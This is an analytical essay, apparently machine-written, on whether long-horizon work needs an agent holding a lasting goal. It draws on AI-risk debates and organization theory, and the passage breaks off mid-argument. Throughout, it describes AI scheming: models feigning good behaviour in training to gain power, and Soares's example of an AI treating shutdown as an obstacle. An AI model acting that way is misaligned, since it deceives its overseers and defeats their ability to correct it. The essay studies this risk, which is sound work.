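# Does long-horizon work need people who hold the goal throughout? Human research organizations as evidence about AI

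## The claim that long tasks need lasting goals

Developers train an AI model by giving it tasks, scoring its behavior, and adjusting it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. A model that scores well may have learned just to do the tasks. Or it may have an aim of its own, and behave well because that is the surest way to get through training and gain more power to pursue that aim. Researchers who study AI risk call behaving well for this reason "scheming."

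They disagree about how likely scheming is. One argument for expecting it starts from the work people will want AI to do, much of which takes months or years. If only an agent with a lasting goal can finish such work, developers who want it done will end up building agents with lasting goals, which scheming requires. Human organizations provide evidence about part of this argument, because they have finished many long projects with staff who mostly came and went.

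### Episodes, and goals that outlast them

The terms come from *Scheming AIs* (2023), a book-length study that Joe Carlsmith wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He names three conditions for scheming. The model must understand that it is in training and what training rewards. It must have goals for what happens after the "episode" ends. And it must conclude that scoring well now will give it or other AIs power that serves those goals. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% for a capable, goal-directed model trained by standard methods on varied long tasks, though he admitted that this was a gut estimate.

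An episode is the stretch of time over which training rewards or penalizes a model for the results of its actions. If a training run starts on January 1 and ends on July 1, no episode in it can be longer than six months, since nothing that happens after July 1 can affect a score. A beyond-episode goal is a goal about what happens after the episode ends.

Suppose a developer trains a model on math problems and allows five minutes for each. The model might learn to care about solving the problem in that time, or it might learn to care about the problem getting solved at all, in which case it would still care next year whether anyone had solved it. Training doesn't require the longer-term goal, but it doesn't necessarily remove it either, because a model that spends its five minutes on the problem earns the same score with either goal. The scores differ only when the longer-term goal draws the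 model away from the task. Carlsmith imagines the model using its five minutes to write an impassioned letter urging the world to solve the problem within the century. The letter earns a low score, so training pushes against the goal that led to it.

What a developer calls an episode may not be one in this sense. Carlsmith, in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, gives the example of an agent that each day can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 to the next day's agent. If a day is really the episode, training should teach the agent to take the point. He describes experiments by Krueger and colleagues in which some simple agents learned to do this. Others, trained with a different algorithm that also ignored later days' rewards, learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time. So short tasks do not guarantee short-term incentives. The length of a job that an AI does after training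 also does not show how long its training episodes were. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents built for long tasks, notes that writers on AI memory often confuse an episode with a session of use.

### The argument in four steps

1. The most valuable work that people will want from AI is long-horizon: nobody knows for months or years whether it has succeeded, and nobody can plan all its steps at the start.
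2. Long-horizon work needs a persistent goal-holder, meaning a person or AI agent that wants the final outcome and keeps steering toward it for the whole length of the work.
3. An AI able to do such work will therefore have beyond-episode goals.
4. Beyond-episode goals are a precondition of scheming.

The opening premise has commercial pressure behind it. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), which describes software for running AI agents on long jobs, observes that how much work people can delegate to an agent increasingly depends on how long a task it can complete. It cites the evaluation group METR, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. METR found that the length of task advanced agents can handle was doubling about every seven months, and more recently every four. The paper adds that the leading coding agents can already work for hours on a single project. That is still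 well short of the months or years in the premise.

The premise that valuable work is long looks right for some important work, but not all of it. In a 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power, Carlsmith judged that many of the tasks people want done are fairly short, though some, such as helping a company grow over five years, are not. He also thinks that much AI safety research could consist of short pieces that a supervisor checks one at a time, such as an experiment, a paper, or a search through code for bugs.

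The last step is a modest claim, because a lasting goal can be necessary for scheming without being enough to cause it. A model with a goal about next year might see no use in power, or no realistic way to get it. The goal must also reach far enough ahead for the model to gain power and then use it. An AI that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes might benefit from stolen computing capacity but have no time to steal it. Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) defines scheming more broadly, as covertly pursuing unintended and misaligned goals, which a model could do within a single task. Evidence about lasting goals bears on scheming in Carlsmith's narrower sense but doesn't resolve the rest of Apollo's concern.

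If a project takes ten years and no training run lasts that long, an AI that wants the project to succeed has a goal that extends beyond any episode in its training. Developers could still try to produce such an AI by rewarding it after a short time for actions that look likely to help the project later, though Carlsmith warns that such judgments are noisy and could instill a long-term goal other than the intended one. But this reasoning applies only if the AI itself holds the goal. Even if a project needs someone to hold its goal throughout, that could be a human.

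The remaining step is the claim that long-horizon work needs a persistent goal-holder at all. It is the only one of the four steps that we can test with evidence from human organizations, because it is about the work rather than who does it, and people have carried out many long projects. Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, defends it by arguing that unexpected obstacles keep upsetting plans, so only something that keeps correcting course toward its target will reach it. Soares uses "wanting" to mean only this observable steering, which implies nothing about feelings.

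### Who in the organization has to hold the goal

A hypothetical company spends ten years developing a drug for a kidney disease. Its founder wants the drug to reach patients, raises the money and is still arguing over the dosing of the final trial in year nine. She is a persistent goal-holder. Most of the others are bounded-role contributors, who do a defined part of the work for a limited time and answer only for that part. A contract laboratory makes the compound to an agreed purity. Another runs the safety study in rats. Postdocs, researchers a few years past their doctorates, come for two years each to study the protein the drug is supposed to block, and leave with publications that help them find their next job.

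The company also has written targets, which are plans, specifications, budgets or tests that record the aim outside anyone's head. They include a two-page description of the drug the company is trying to make, a schedule for releasing money when the compound passes certain tests, and the criteria for success in the final trial. A contractor who has never met a kidney patient can work to these documents.

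The claim that such a program "needs a persistent goal-holder" can mean several things, and people who cite human organizations do not always mean the same one.

On the strong reading, every main contributor must hold the long-run goal. Two-year postdocs could then do routine work but could not supply anything the program depends on, and neither could a contractor who cares only about purity and payment. Because this claim is universal, a few clear exceptions would refute it. One would be a postdoc who worked out how the protein changes shape, a finding on which the whole design of the drug rested, and who had left for an unrelated job by year four. The claim would gain support if programs that give their hardest problems to short-term staff failed more often than similar programs that keep people for the duration. Any such test has to define "main contributor" beforehand, for instance as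 someone whose part the program could not have done without, so that a defender of the claim can't dismiss each counterexample by reclassifying the postdoc as a helper.

The middle reading requires only that at least one participant hold the long-run goal at any given time, and that person can change. If the founder dies in year four and her deputy adopts the goal, the condition is still met, even though no single person has wanted the drug for all ten years. To count against this reading, a program would have to stay on course through a long stretch in which nobody holds the goal and something unexpected happens. Suppose nobody holds the goal in year six, when the rat study finds liver damage. If the contractors carry on with the old plan, they show only that the plan was good up to that point. If the payment schedule and the written criteria lead them to drop the compound and pursue a safer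 one, that counts against the middle reading. The reading gains support if the work stalls or loses direction after the founder's death and recovers when somebody new adopts the goal.

Such evidence is easy to misread. When a program survives its founder's death, someone else may have held the goal without outsiders noticing, such as a stubborn chief chemist or an investor whose child has the disease. A program that collapses may have lost her contacts, her reputation with lenders or her knowledge of the chemistry, and any of these losses could end it even if someone else wanted the drug just as much. A study that uses deaths to test the middle reading therefore needs a way to distinguish the effect of losing the goal from the effect of losing a talented, well-connected person.

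On the weak reading, something must keep the work on course, but it can be a written target or an incentive rather than a mind. The payment schedule might do this, and so might a regulator's test that every drug must pass, combined with the profit from passing it. A drug that reached patients although no person, plan, test or payment had pushed toward it would be evidence against this reading. Accidental discoveries come closest, but turning one into an approved drug takes years of directed work, so cases with no direction at all are probably rare.

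The strong reading implies the middle one, which implies the weak one. Almost nobody would deny the weak reading, so the dispute is over whether either of the stronger readings is true. A successful company with a well-written plan does not settle this, because it may also have had a determined founder. The informative cases are those where the plan remained but neither the founder nor anyone like her did.

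### What each reading would mean for AI

If the strong reading is correct, the four-step argument faces few serious objections. Any AI that did a main part of a ten-year program would need goals that extend to year ten, and a company that replaced its scientists with AI systems would be staffing its laboratories with systems that have beyond-episode goals.

On the middle reading, the founder who holds the goal could remain human while AI systems do the chemistry. In 2022 Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, compared two imaginary firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. They classed engineering and software development as work with short-term goals, because others can judge a bridge design or a program when it is finished. They classed company leadership as long-term, because nobody can judge a strategy with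 confidence until the firm has carried it out. They argued that most of AI's usefulness would come from the short-term jobs. On the middle reading, the danger lies mainly in the founder's role, and it grows if competition pushes companies to give that role to an AI.

If only the weak reading is true, AI systems could do all ten years of work without any of them having a lasting goal. Each would design a molecule or review a trial, receive its score for that piece and stop, while documents and tests carried the aim from one system to the next. Eric Drexler of Oxford has argued for organizing powerful AI in roughly this way, as "open agencies" instead of single opaque agents. His *Role Architectures* describes AI systems in specific roles that perform "episodic tasks with designated inputs and action spaces," much as a bounded-role contributor does.

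Small versions of the arrangement already exist. *OneDayAgent* (2026) describes a "harness," the software around a model that feeds it tasks and stores its results. The harness splits a long request into an ordered list of subtasks and gives the model one local objective at a time. It keeps the original request as a written target that every subtask must serve, and a later stage assembles the answers into a finished product. *The Horizon Gap* reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, and it treats long-term memory as a property of the whole system. But these tasks are everyday errands, each started by a person who wanted it done, and they are weak evidence about a decade of laboratory work.

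The best-known thought experiment on this side, from Carlsmith, has the same gap. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI proposes each next step and cares only about the reward it gets for that proposal. If the person can recognize a good step without being able to invent one, a year of such steps might earn the billion. Carlsmith suggests thinking of this AI as a succession of distinct agents, each with a very short horizon. The example is evidence against the strong reading, since the AI does the hardest thinking without caring about the final outcome. It isn't evidence against the middle reading, because the person wants the billion dollars throughout.

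Carlsmith grants several objections to relying on such systems. Some tasks may be too hard for a supervisor to judge step by step, such as building steerable nanotechnology, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's favored example. Developers may be unable to keep a model's goals short even if they try. A powerful short-horizon system may be easy to convert into a long-horizon one, and systems that pursue the long-term goal directly may work better. The last objection would hold even if the weak reading were true. A drug program that can run without a persistent goal-holder may still be slower or cost more than one that has a founder, and a company in a race may care mostly about speed.

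Another question is what to count as the agent. In the 2025 essay, Carlsmith wrote that splitting an AI agent into modules might make it safer, but that his analysis of power-seeking would still apply to the assembled whole. If a drug program's documents, tests and AI workers together keep returning to the same target after every setback, the program is, viewed from outside, steering toward an outcome. Its individual workers may have no reason to deceive anyone about year ten, but that does not settle how the whole program would respond if its owners tried to stop it.

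## How each side argues from firms and projects

### Obstacles, and why a plan can't replace a planner

Soares uses chess as an example in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. A program that wins however its opponent moves is reliably steering the board toward checkmate, as though checkmate were its goal. Soares thinks people succeed at long real-world projects in a similar way, by steering toward the same target whatever surprises come up. If every surprise sent them toward a different target, they would reach the original one only by luck.

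He borrows an example from Yudkowsky to illustrate his purely behavioral sense of "wanting." Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to talk about its goals.

Soares admits that the connection between finishing long tasks and wanting things feels almost tautological to him, which is both a strength and a weakness of his argument. If wanting an outcome just means bringing it about despite many obstacles, then anything that reliably finishes long projects wants to finish them. By that definition the kidney-drug company as a whole wants to finish its project, but the chemist, or an AI working beside her, may want nothing beyond a clean batch by Friday. The argument supports a conclusion about the AI only if the AI does the entire job. If the AI is one main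 contributor among many, Soares needs the strong reading. The middle reading would be enough to conclude that some AI in the company has a lasting goal, but only with the added premise that the goal-holder is an AI and not the founder.

In an earlier comment, which a reader quoted under the post, Soares argued that it would be impractical for the company to write down the whole plan at the start and hire people to follow it. Suppose the company runs one experiment a month for five years, and each has three possible results. A complete plan needs an instruction for every sequence of results, and there are 3<sup>60</sup> of those, or about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup>, only one of which will happen. Besides storing all these instructions, the company would have to work them out in advance. The right response to a surprising result is often to rethink how the disease works, so whoever wrote the plan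 would have to do that rethinking for every result that might happen. It takes far less work to keep a reasoner running and let it think through the results that do happen.

Soares drew a lesson for "oracles," AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle asked for a plan to do something hard might find none or run out of time. It might return a plan with a step that amounts to "run a reasoner and do what it recommends." Or it might ask for news as events unfold and give one action at a time. The last two cases are the useful ones, and in both, some system is still reasoning years into the work. Developers have to worry about that system's goals regardless of what they call it.

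This is a good argument against a written target that lists every step, but a weaker one against a target that states the aim and leaves the steps to whoever is on duty. It also doesn't establish that the reasoner in year six must be the one from year one, or must care about year ten. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pressed this point in the comments, saying he saw no reason why people couldn't ask, each time something new happens, which action would best achieve X. An AI that answers well might want X or might only want to give a good answer.

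### Christiano on answering and wanting

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had raised this objection first. He proposed a test for whether a system wants a goal or is only answering a question about how to reach it. The test takes a system that is good at saying which action would achieve X and asks it about Y instead. If its advice about Y is equally good, its skill is in predicting what actions lead to, and the goal came from the question. People who use such a system can change what it pursues by changing the prompt. But arguments that AI is dangerous depend heavily on people being unable to control, or test, what the AI wants. Christiano thought Soares's argument was persuasive mostly because it switched between these two senses of "want".

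A commenter closer to Soares's view answered that an AI which wants whatever its prompt tells it to want still wants something. On this view, Soares set out to show only that long-horizon ability goes with wanting, and whether people can see and control what an AI wants is a separate question. That seems a fair defense of the post's title, but it abandons much of the argument's purpose. Soares ends the post with an AI that treats an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle, and an AI whose goal changes with its prompt has no obvious reason to do that.

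Soares's other claim concerns the gap between the two senses. He holds that an AI which pursues targets robustly need not pursue the ones its developers trained it on. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans ended up wanting things like good meals and the admiration of friends, as became plain when they invented birth control. Similarly, a system that answers hard questions of every kind might do so to serve some other goal. This is possible, but Soares says he offers even less argument for it than for his main claim. Even if it is true, the other goal need not take priority in every conflict. In a December 2024 review of the post, Steven Byrnes pointed out that people pursue long-run goals while also wanting to act with integrity, and that an AI might do the same. The founder of the drug company may want the drug approved more than anything and still refuse to falsify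 a trial.

Christiano explained the origin of dangerous wants differently. He thought a system that earns high reward in many different settings is especially likely to want reward, or something that goes along with it. On his account, this tendency grows with general competence and isn't specially tied to task length. If he is right, organizations that finish ten-year projects with short-term staff offer reassurance about what the work requires, but little evidence about what training will produce. His reply to Soares requires only that the strong reading be false. In that reply, somebody outside the system still asks about X each time, and that person may want X for years.

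### Whether a corporation's parts want what it achieves

Greenblatt extended the argument from single systems to firms. He imagined training an AI to pursue six-month objectives by having a human review one hour of its actions at a time and rate how promising they look for the objective. He argued that an AI trained this way is much more likely to want the reviewer's approval than the result six months away. He allowed that it might perform worse than an AI trained on the final result, but thought it was unclear how much worse. Training on long-run results is also very expensive, even when the "long run" is two hours. More generally, people could build systems that achieve long-run goals even though the components doing the core work don't want those goals. He said this seemed common for corporations.

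Another commenter doubted that Greenblatt could name a corporation that fits the description well. The commenter thought that a corporation's tree of supervisors gives employees many real wants that align with the firm's goals, along with some resistance. On this view, employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy their own bosses, and each boss sets up strong incentives for the level below. Greenblatt agreed that employees want things but questioned whether any of those wants had to be long-term. He added that how far ahead the wants extend seems to matter a lot for danger.

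Neither gave a case, so their exchange is best read as two hypotheses. In the drug company, a chemist wants her supervisor to approve of this quarter's compound. The supervisor wants a good annual review from the head of research, who wants the founder to renew the budget. None of these goals extends past a year. The tree explains why the chemist works hard without caring about patients in year ten. To that extent, it supports Greenblatt against the strong reading.

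But higher up the tree, the founder judges the head of research by whether the year's work brought the drug nearer. If she does this because she wants the drug, the company has a persistent goal-holder at the top, who passes her goal down in annual pieces. Elsewhere in the discussion, Greenblatt compared an AI agent to a shortsighted employee whom a manager with longer-term aims keeps redirecting, which matches the middle reading. If instead the founder only wants to please investors, who only want a higher share price by December, then nobody in the tree has a long-term goal. The ten-year aim must then come from something like the share price itself, since investors might pay more for shares in December if the drug looks likely to succeed later. A firm of this second kind would be evidence against the middle reading, but nobody in the exchange gave an example of one.

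One commenter argued, much as Carlsmith does about modular agents, that a language model alone might contain no troubling goal, while a larger system that included the software prompting it might behave like an agent with one. Whether a firm passes Soares's behavioral test would likewise depend on where one draws the boundary of the system.

### Drexler's agencies and the flight to the Moon

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) develops a much fuller version of the firm whose parts have limited aims. He takes up Soares's example of a superintelligent AI that is told to cure cancer and might kidnap human test subjects, since nothing in the goal rules it out. Drexler answers that biomedical research is made up of many tasks. Some people develop techniques or run experiments, while others allocate money and manage projects. Competitors and reviewers criticize their work, and regulators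 and legislatures oversee it. Drexler argues that AI systems could take on the technical and managerial jobs separately, and that human oversight would remain because laws and institutional rules already require it.

In Drexler's later proposal for open agencies, people prompt several AI models with a goal, and the models generate competing plans. Other models, built or trained differently, criticize the plans and help select one. Task-oriented agents then carry it out in increments, within schedules and budgets, while independent monitors check the results and send the plan back for revision. Drexler thinks a single agent is fine for driving a car, but that this structure suits work that combines many skills over time, such as developing a drug. The proposal limits the roles, but a model of any ability could fill any of them, so the models need not be kept specialized or weak.

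Drexler's later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, bases the proposal on human precedent. Institutions already divide ambitious projects among planners, decision-makers, operational units and monitors, and "no unified agent controls the whole, yet human-built spacecraft reach the Moon." Nobody understood every component of a Moon rocket or made every decision about it. But a program manager could want the landing for years while understanding little about the guidance computer, and Apollo had program managers. The Moon flights are therefore good evidence that control and knowledge can be spread widely, but they do little to support or undermine the middle reading.

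Much depends on who in an open agency would notice that the goal needs revising. Monitors catch failures that somebody thought to look for. If the rat study finds liver damage, a monitor compares the result with the written limits and the planners revise the plan. But suppose that in year seven an outside laboratory shows that the protein the drug blocks is a by-product of the kidney disease, not a cause. The compound is still pure, spending is on budget, and the drug still blocks the protein, so every part of the agency can report success on a drug that will help nobody. To see the problem, someone must compare the written target with the reason for having it.

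Drexler's account of monitoring in the open-agency model includes revising plans. In the later essay, assessment also feeds into revising "both means and ends," but the essay doesn't assign the revision of ends to a particular role. An agency could make that revision a bounded task. Once a quarter, a reviewer with no stake in the program might read the new literature and report whether the drug, if it worked as specified, would still help patients. The reviewer could forget the program between reports. But somebody would first have to put that question in the procedures, and somebody would have to act on an unwelcome answer when the planners and contractors all had reasons to continue.

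In the 2019 report, Drexler argues that people can keep making strategic decisions even if AI takes over tactical ones, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. Companies and armies have a reason to hand tactical decisions to AI because it is faster. Strategic decisions are slower and matter more, and an AI able to make an excellent decision could instead suggest several excellent options and let people choose. He cites American nuclear strategy, which people have revised over decades even though it provides for very fast responses. He notes that people normally revise long-term strategies as circumstances and preferences change, so adopting one need not mean a long-term commitment.

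This answers the fear that competition will force people to give up strategic control, at least for decisions that can wait a few days. It also shows that Drexler has to deny little of the middle reading. He needs the strong reading to be false, so that capable AI systems can fill the roles without wanting the final outcome, but he can accept that a human decision-maker wants it throughout. Only an agency with no people at the top would have to rely on the weak reading alone, and his design keeps people there.

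### Earning a billion dollars one approved step at a time

Carlsmith's billion-dollar example reduces the agency to one supervisor and one AI, which makes it easier to see what the supervisor must be able to do. He offered it in reply to people who argue that making the world safe from AI will take an act so large and far beyond human ability that only an AI with long-term goals could carry it out. Carlsmith thinks this argument confuses needing powerful thinking about the long term with needing a thinker whose own goals are long-term. The AI in his example thinks about next December because the supervisor rewards proposals that will pay off by then, and it would think about something else if the rewards changed.

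He considers the objection that any process able to steer events toward such an unlikely result must contain the dangerous sort of AI somewhere. He answers that the AI supplies foresight only in the form the supervisor rewards. If the supervisor reliably picks out steps that are legal, ethical and likely to work, the AI's best route to its reward is to propose such steps. This requires that the AI not be powerful enough to seize control of the reward process, and that the supervisor be able to recognize a good next step, including whether it is ethical. Otherwise the plan could involve gaining power by improper means, whatever the AI's final goal.

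The second condition is more demanding than it sounds, because the person must meet it repeatedly. Suppose the person judges one step a week, has the same independent chance *p* of approving a bad step each time, and a single bad step ruins the venture. The chance of getting through the year is (1 − *p*)<sup>52</sup>, which is about 59% with an error rate of 1% and about 7% with an error rate of 5%. For a ten-year drug program, with 520 weekly steps, even the 1% rate leaves a chance of about half a percent. These figures overstate the risk, because real mistakes can often be repaired and the AI in the example adjusts its proposals to whatever has happened. Still, a step-by-step supervisor of long-horizon work must either make errors very rarely or notice them in time to recover, and noticing is harder when the consequences take years to appear.

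Carlsmith observes that an AI rewarded for persuading its supervisor may produce plans that look good but don't work. A supervisor who fails to recognize this loses money, but nobody designed the plans to bring about a takeover. Carlsmith considers this a much better failure than the one people fear from an AI with long-term goals. That is reasonable, provided the AI really does care only about its short-term reward.

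Like the person who wants the billion, the boss in Greenblatt's exchange has to know what the steps are for. She can run a ten-year program through staff who think a year ahead only if she can recognize a good year's work. Carlsmith doesn't expect developers to stop at this arrangement, because companies want help with next year's profits. Even safety training can concern distant outcomes, since a developer that trains a model to refuse to help build a bomb wants it to refuse even when the bomb won't go off for a decade.

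### Whether a chief executive needs to be an AI

Some good steps are hard to recognize even for a careful supervisor. In chess, a program may give up its queen because it has an answer to every reply, and the only full explanation is an enormous tree of moves. Barak and Edelman use this problem to distinguish two kinds of AI help. An "AI advisor" suggests a decision, such as selling a product at a loss, and explains how it improves something the leader can follow, such as market share. An "AI CEO" follows a strategy that nobody can summarize and that works only if the company sticks with it, so the board would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies would beat ordinary ones. They argue that the world is so chaotic that, beyond some horizon, even a very sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule, as with the weather.

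Soares draws a different lesson from the same unpredictability, but the two arguments are compatible. Unpredictability makes planning far ahead less valuable, but it may make it more valuable to keep pursuing a goal after several plans have failed. An AI could be no better than people at planning far ahead and still be much better at persisting. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay added that some long-run advantages last even when events are chaotic, since whoever accumulates resources and technology can use them in whatever future arrives.

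Barak and Edelman try to cast doubt on the hypothesis that, in several important fields, only AI systems with long-term goals will be powerful. Their main evidence about people is a study by Dal Bó and colleagues of Swedish men's scores on cognitive tests for army entrance. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Doctors averaged 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman reason that if the ability to process information were the key to leading a company, executives would come from about the top 0.1%, roughly three standard deviations above the mean. They infer that an AI's superior intelligence would help it much more as an engineer than as a chief executive.

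Christiano agreed with them that short, well-defined decisions would tend to suit AI best, but he called this inference the weakest part of the essay. He wrote that good executives are quite smart, even if they aren't at the extreme. The many kinds of cognitive ability correlate only modestly, so the best executives need not have the best test scores. Experience also contributes a great deal, and boards make hiring mistakes. He thought the data therefore supported almost no conclusion. If anything, he saw executives' high pay and their tendency to be unusually smart as slight evidence that ability matters a lot in the job. Another commenter cited a study of the same Swedish data that found executives' cognitive ability rising with their companies' assets and with their pay, though the effect was not very large. In the original essay's table, ability also rises with firm size, from 0.4 standard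 deviations above the mean at the smallest firms to 0.85 at the largest.

Christiano has the stronger argument here. His larger objection was that training might give AI systems long-term goals even if nobody needed them to have any, and no fact about executives could rule that out. The way the essay sorts jobs is also a problem. One reader objected that scientists have long-term programs too, citing the mathematician Richard Hamilton. Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before it was clear that the outline would work, and Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The case counts against treating science as a series of separate papers that others can judge once they are finished, but it doesn't show that one person must hold the goal from start to finish, since Perelman could take up Hamilton's outline and adopt the goal himself.

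Barak and Edelman's argument requires the strong reading to be false, because it assumes that their engineers and advisors can do most of the valuable work with short-term goals. It is compatible with the middle reading as long as a human chief executive, with AI help, can compete with an AI one. The Swedish scores are weak evidence about that competition. They are not evidence about whether a company needs someone who holds the same goal for ten years, because the army tested how well young men could reason, not how long they would stick with an aim.

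## Theories of how an organization keeps an aim its members do not share

Greenblatt and his critics left open how a firm could keep a ten-year aim if its employees look only a year ahead. Organization theorists and economists have worked on versions of this problem for decades, mostly to explain why firms exist and why people in them work hard. Four of their theories describe how an aim can outlast any one person's interest in it.

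### Goals as limits on other people's decisions

Herbert Simon studied organizations by asking how the people in them make decisions. In *Administrative Behavior*, first published in 1947, Simon (1997) observes that the machine gunner fights the battle, but the major probably affects the outcome more than any single gunner does. The major shapes the gunner's decisions by deploying his forces and giving each unit a task, which determines where the gunner will stand and what his objective will be. In a larger organization, several levels of supervisors come between the two, and each level elaborates and modifies the influences from above before passing them on.

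TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of*, a wiki summary of Simon's ideas, describes the result as a hierarchy in which each goal is an end for the people below it and a means for the people above. In the kidney-drug company, the founder wants a treatment that patients can take at home. Her head of chemistry turns that into a requirement for a pill that keeps at room temperature and stays in the blood for a day. A chemist gets a list of properties for the molecule, and the contract laboratory gets a purity limit and a delivery date.

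In his 1964 essay *On the Concept of Organizational Goal*, Simon questioned whether it makes sense to speak of "the" goal. He thought most real decisions were like looking for the cheapest diet that meets a set of nutritional requirements. People look for a course of action that satisfies all the constraints at once, and it is largely arbitrary which constraint they call the goal.

The essay also separates goals from motives. A goal, as Simon uses the word, is a premise that enters a decision, such as "the batch must be 99% pure." A motive is whatever leads a person to accept that premise. A chemist may accept it because she needs the salary or likes the work. Her motives strongly influence whether she takes the job and stays in it, but while she is there, her role supplies most of the premises for her decisions. A company can therefore seek profit even though profit enters most employees'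 decisions only indirectly, as a limit on costs or a deadline.

This is a direct argument against the strong reading. The chemist may find the molecule the whole program depends on, and she needs only the list of properties and a reason to take it seriously.

But a list of constraints usually leaves many acceptable answers, and Simon noticed that the way people search affects which one they find. They can use a constraint to come up with candidates or only to test candidates they already have. A chemist who starts from potent molecules and checks them for safety will tend to choose a more potent drug than one who starts from safe molecules and checks them for potency, even if both work from the same list. The difference may be one that nobody at the company intended. If the list itself is wrong, every level will pass the error down just as it would a good list.

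Little (2019), in *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations*, identifies authority, loyalty and training as the main influences Simon had in mind. Simon described his book as "generally upbeat about organizations," but Little, who is interested in why organizations go wrong, thinks Simon was too optimistic.

Staff may not be indifferent to their organization's aims. Simon (1991), in *Organizations and Markets*, complained that economists who explain organizations only by incentives and information leave out authority, coordination and "identification," people's tendency to adopt their organization's aims as their own. The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton (2005) wrote that the US Army uses its academy at West Point to change what cadets want, so that they think of themselves above all as officers and feel bad when they fall short of an officer's ideals. The Army would have little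 reason to do this if orders and pay were enough. Still, a cadet who wants to be a good officer can bring that wish to many short postings without also wanting any particular campaign to succeed ten years from now.

### Careers that overlap

The chemist can learn what good work is from a list of properties, but the list gives her no reason to do it when she could leave the effort to her colleagues. Crémer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, offered a reason that does not depend on loyalty. He treated an organization as a game that never ends, played by people who each take part for a limited time.

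The problem is easiest to see in a group whose members all start and finish together. Suppose that in each round, a person's work benefits the group but leaves that person worse off. Nobody will work in the last round, because the others will have no later chance to reward or punish them. Everyone can foresee this, so nobody has a reason to work in the round before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* (1989) gives the standard result that the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect in every round. It also shows that a group able to expel defectors can sometimes cooperate even when the number of rounds is finite.

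Crémer's model changes when members arrive and leave. An invented example shows how this helps. Three members of a team each serve three years, and every year the most senior one leaves and a newcomer arrives. A year's effort takes 3 units of utility from the worker and gives 2 to each of the three members, including the worker. The total benefit is 6, but the worker ends up 1 unit worse off.

The team has a rule that members work in their first two years and may coast in their third. If anyone breaks the rule, everybody permanently stops working.

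| Year of service | Benefit from the two who work | Cost of own effort | Net gain this year | Gains in later years if the rule holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Third | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

A second-year member who shirks saves 3 and loses 2, so she gains 1 this year but gives up the 4 she would have received next year. A first-year member would give up 5, so both work. The threat to stop working is believable because anyone who works alone loses 1. If all three members had arrived together and the team closed when they left, nobody would have worked.

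The arrangement works only if the team has no known closing date, since a known date would restore the backward reasoning. Some risk of closure is tolerable. If the team has a chance *q* of continuing from each year to the next, a first-year member expects 1 + *q* + 4*q*<sup>2</sup> from working and 2 from shirking, so she works as long as *q* is above about 0.39. Members must also be able to see who shirked, and newcomers must learn what happened before they came. Lagunoff and Matsui (2001), in *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games*, studied this last condition using a model in which members have no memory of events before their own tenure, so a great deal depends on what their predecessors tell them.

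Crémer applied the theory to careers and showed that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. A likely reason, based on the table, is that newcomers have the most to lose if cooperation ends. In a related model, Dickson and Shepsle, in *Working and Shirking*, found equilibria in which the young contribute and the old stop. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved much more generally that an organization can come close to sustaining any outcome that benefits all its members, if their careers and the periods in which they overlap are long enough.

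Kandori's result is only partly reassuring, because outcomes that benefit all the members include some that are bad for everyone else. A drug company's staff could use the same rewards and threats to keep one another quiet about a failing compound. The theory explains how a group maintains effort, but it assumes that the effort produces something the members value. If the protein turns out to be the wrong one, the team in the example will keep working on it as long as the benefits continue.

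Experiments also suggest that people do not easily cooperate in this way. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (Xu and Potters, 2018) studied two-person organizations, some of which replaced one member at a time and some both at once. It found at best weak support for the idea that overlap between old and new members increases cooperation. Newcomers paid attention to what had happened before they arrived, as the theory predicts, but not enough to raise cooperation by much. In *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Verbon, 1998), subjects left to themselves failed to take advantage of the game's structure. Some began to do so when the experimenters recommended cooperating until somebody defected. A real organization may need somebody to teach the rule and defend it, which the mathematical theory leaves out.

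### Selling the project before it pays

The workers in Crémer's model care about next year because they will still be there. An owner who is about to leave has reason to care about the organization's future because a buyer may pay more if its prospects are good.

Suppose a project will pay 100 in year 10 and the interest rate is 5%. Its owner plans to sell it after one year. She can spend 2 now to raise the payoff to 110.

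The extra 10 will arrive long after the owner has left. A buyer at the end of year 1 will be nine years from the payoff, so the extra 10 will be worth 10/1.05<sup>9</sup>, or about 6.45, to that buyer. If the buyer can see the improvement, the price rises by that amount. Discounted by one more year, the increase is worth 6.14 to the owner today, the same as if she kept the project for all ten years. She therefore gains by spending 2 on the improvement, even if she does not care about year 10.

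Now suppose the buyer notices the improvement only with probability *p*, and pays nothing extra otherwise. A risk-neutral owner, who cares only about the average result, expects to gain 6.14*p*. The improvement costs 2, so she invests only if *p* is above about 0.33. Below that, she turns down an improvement worth three times its cost, though an owner who planned to stay would make it.

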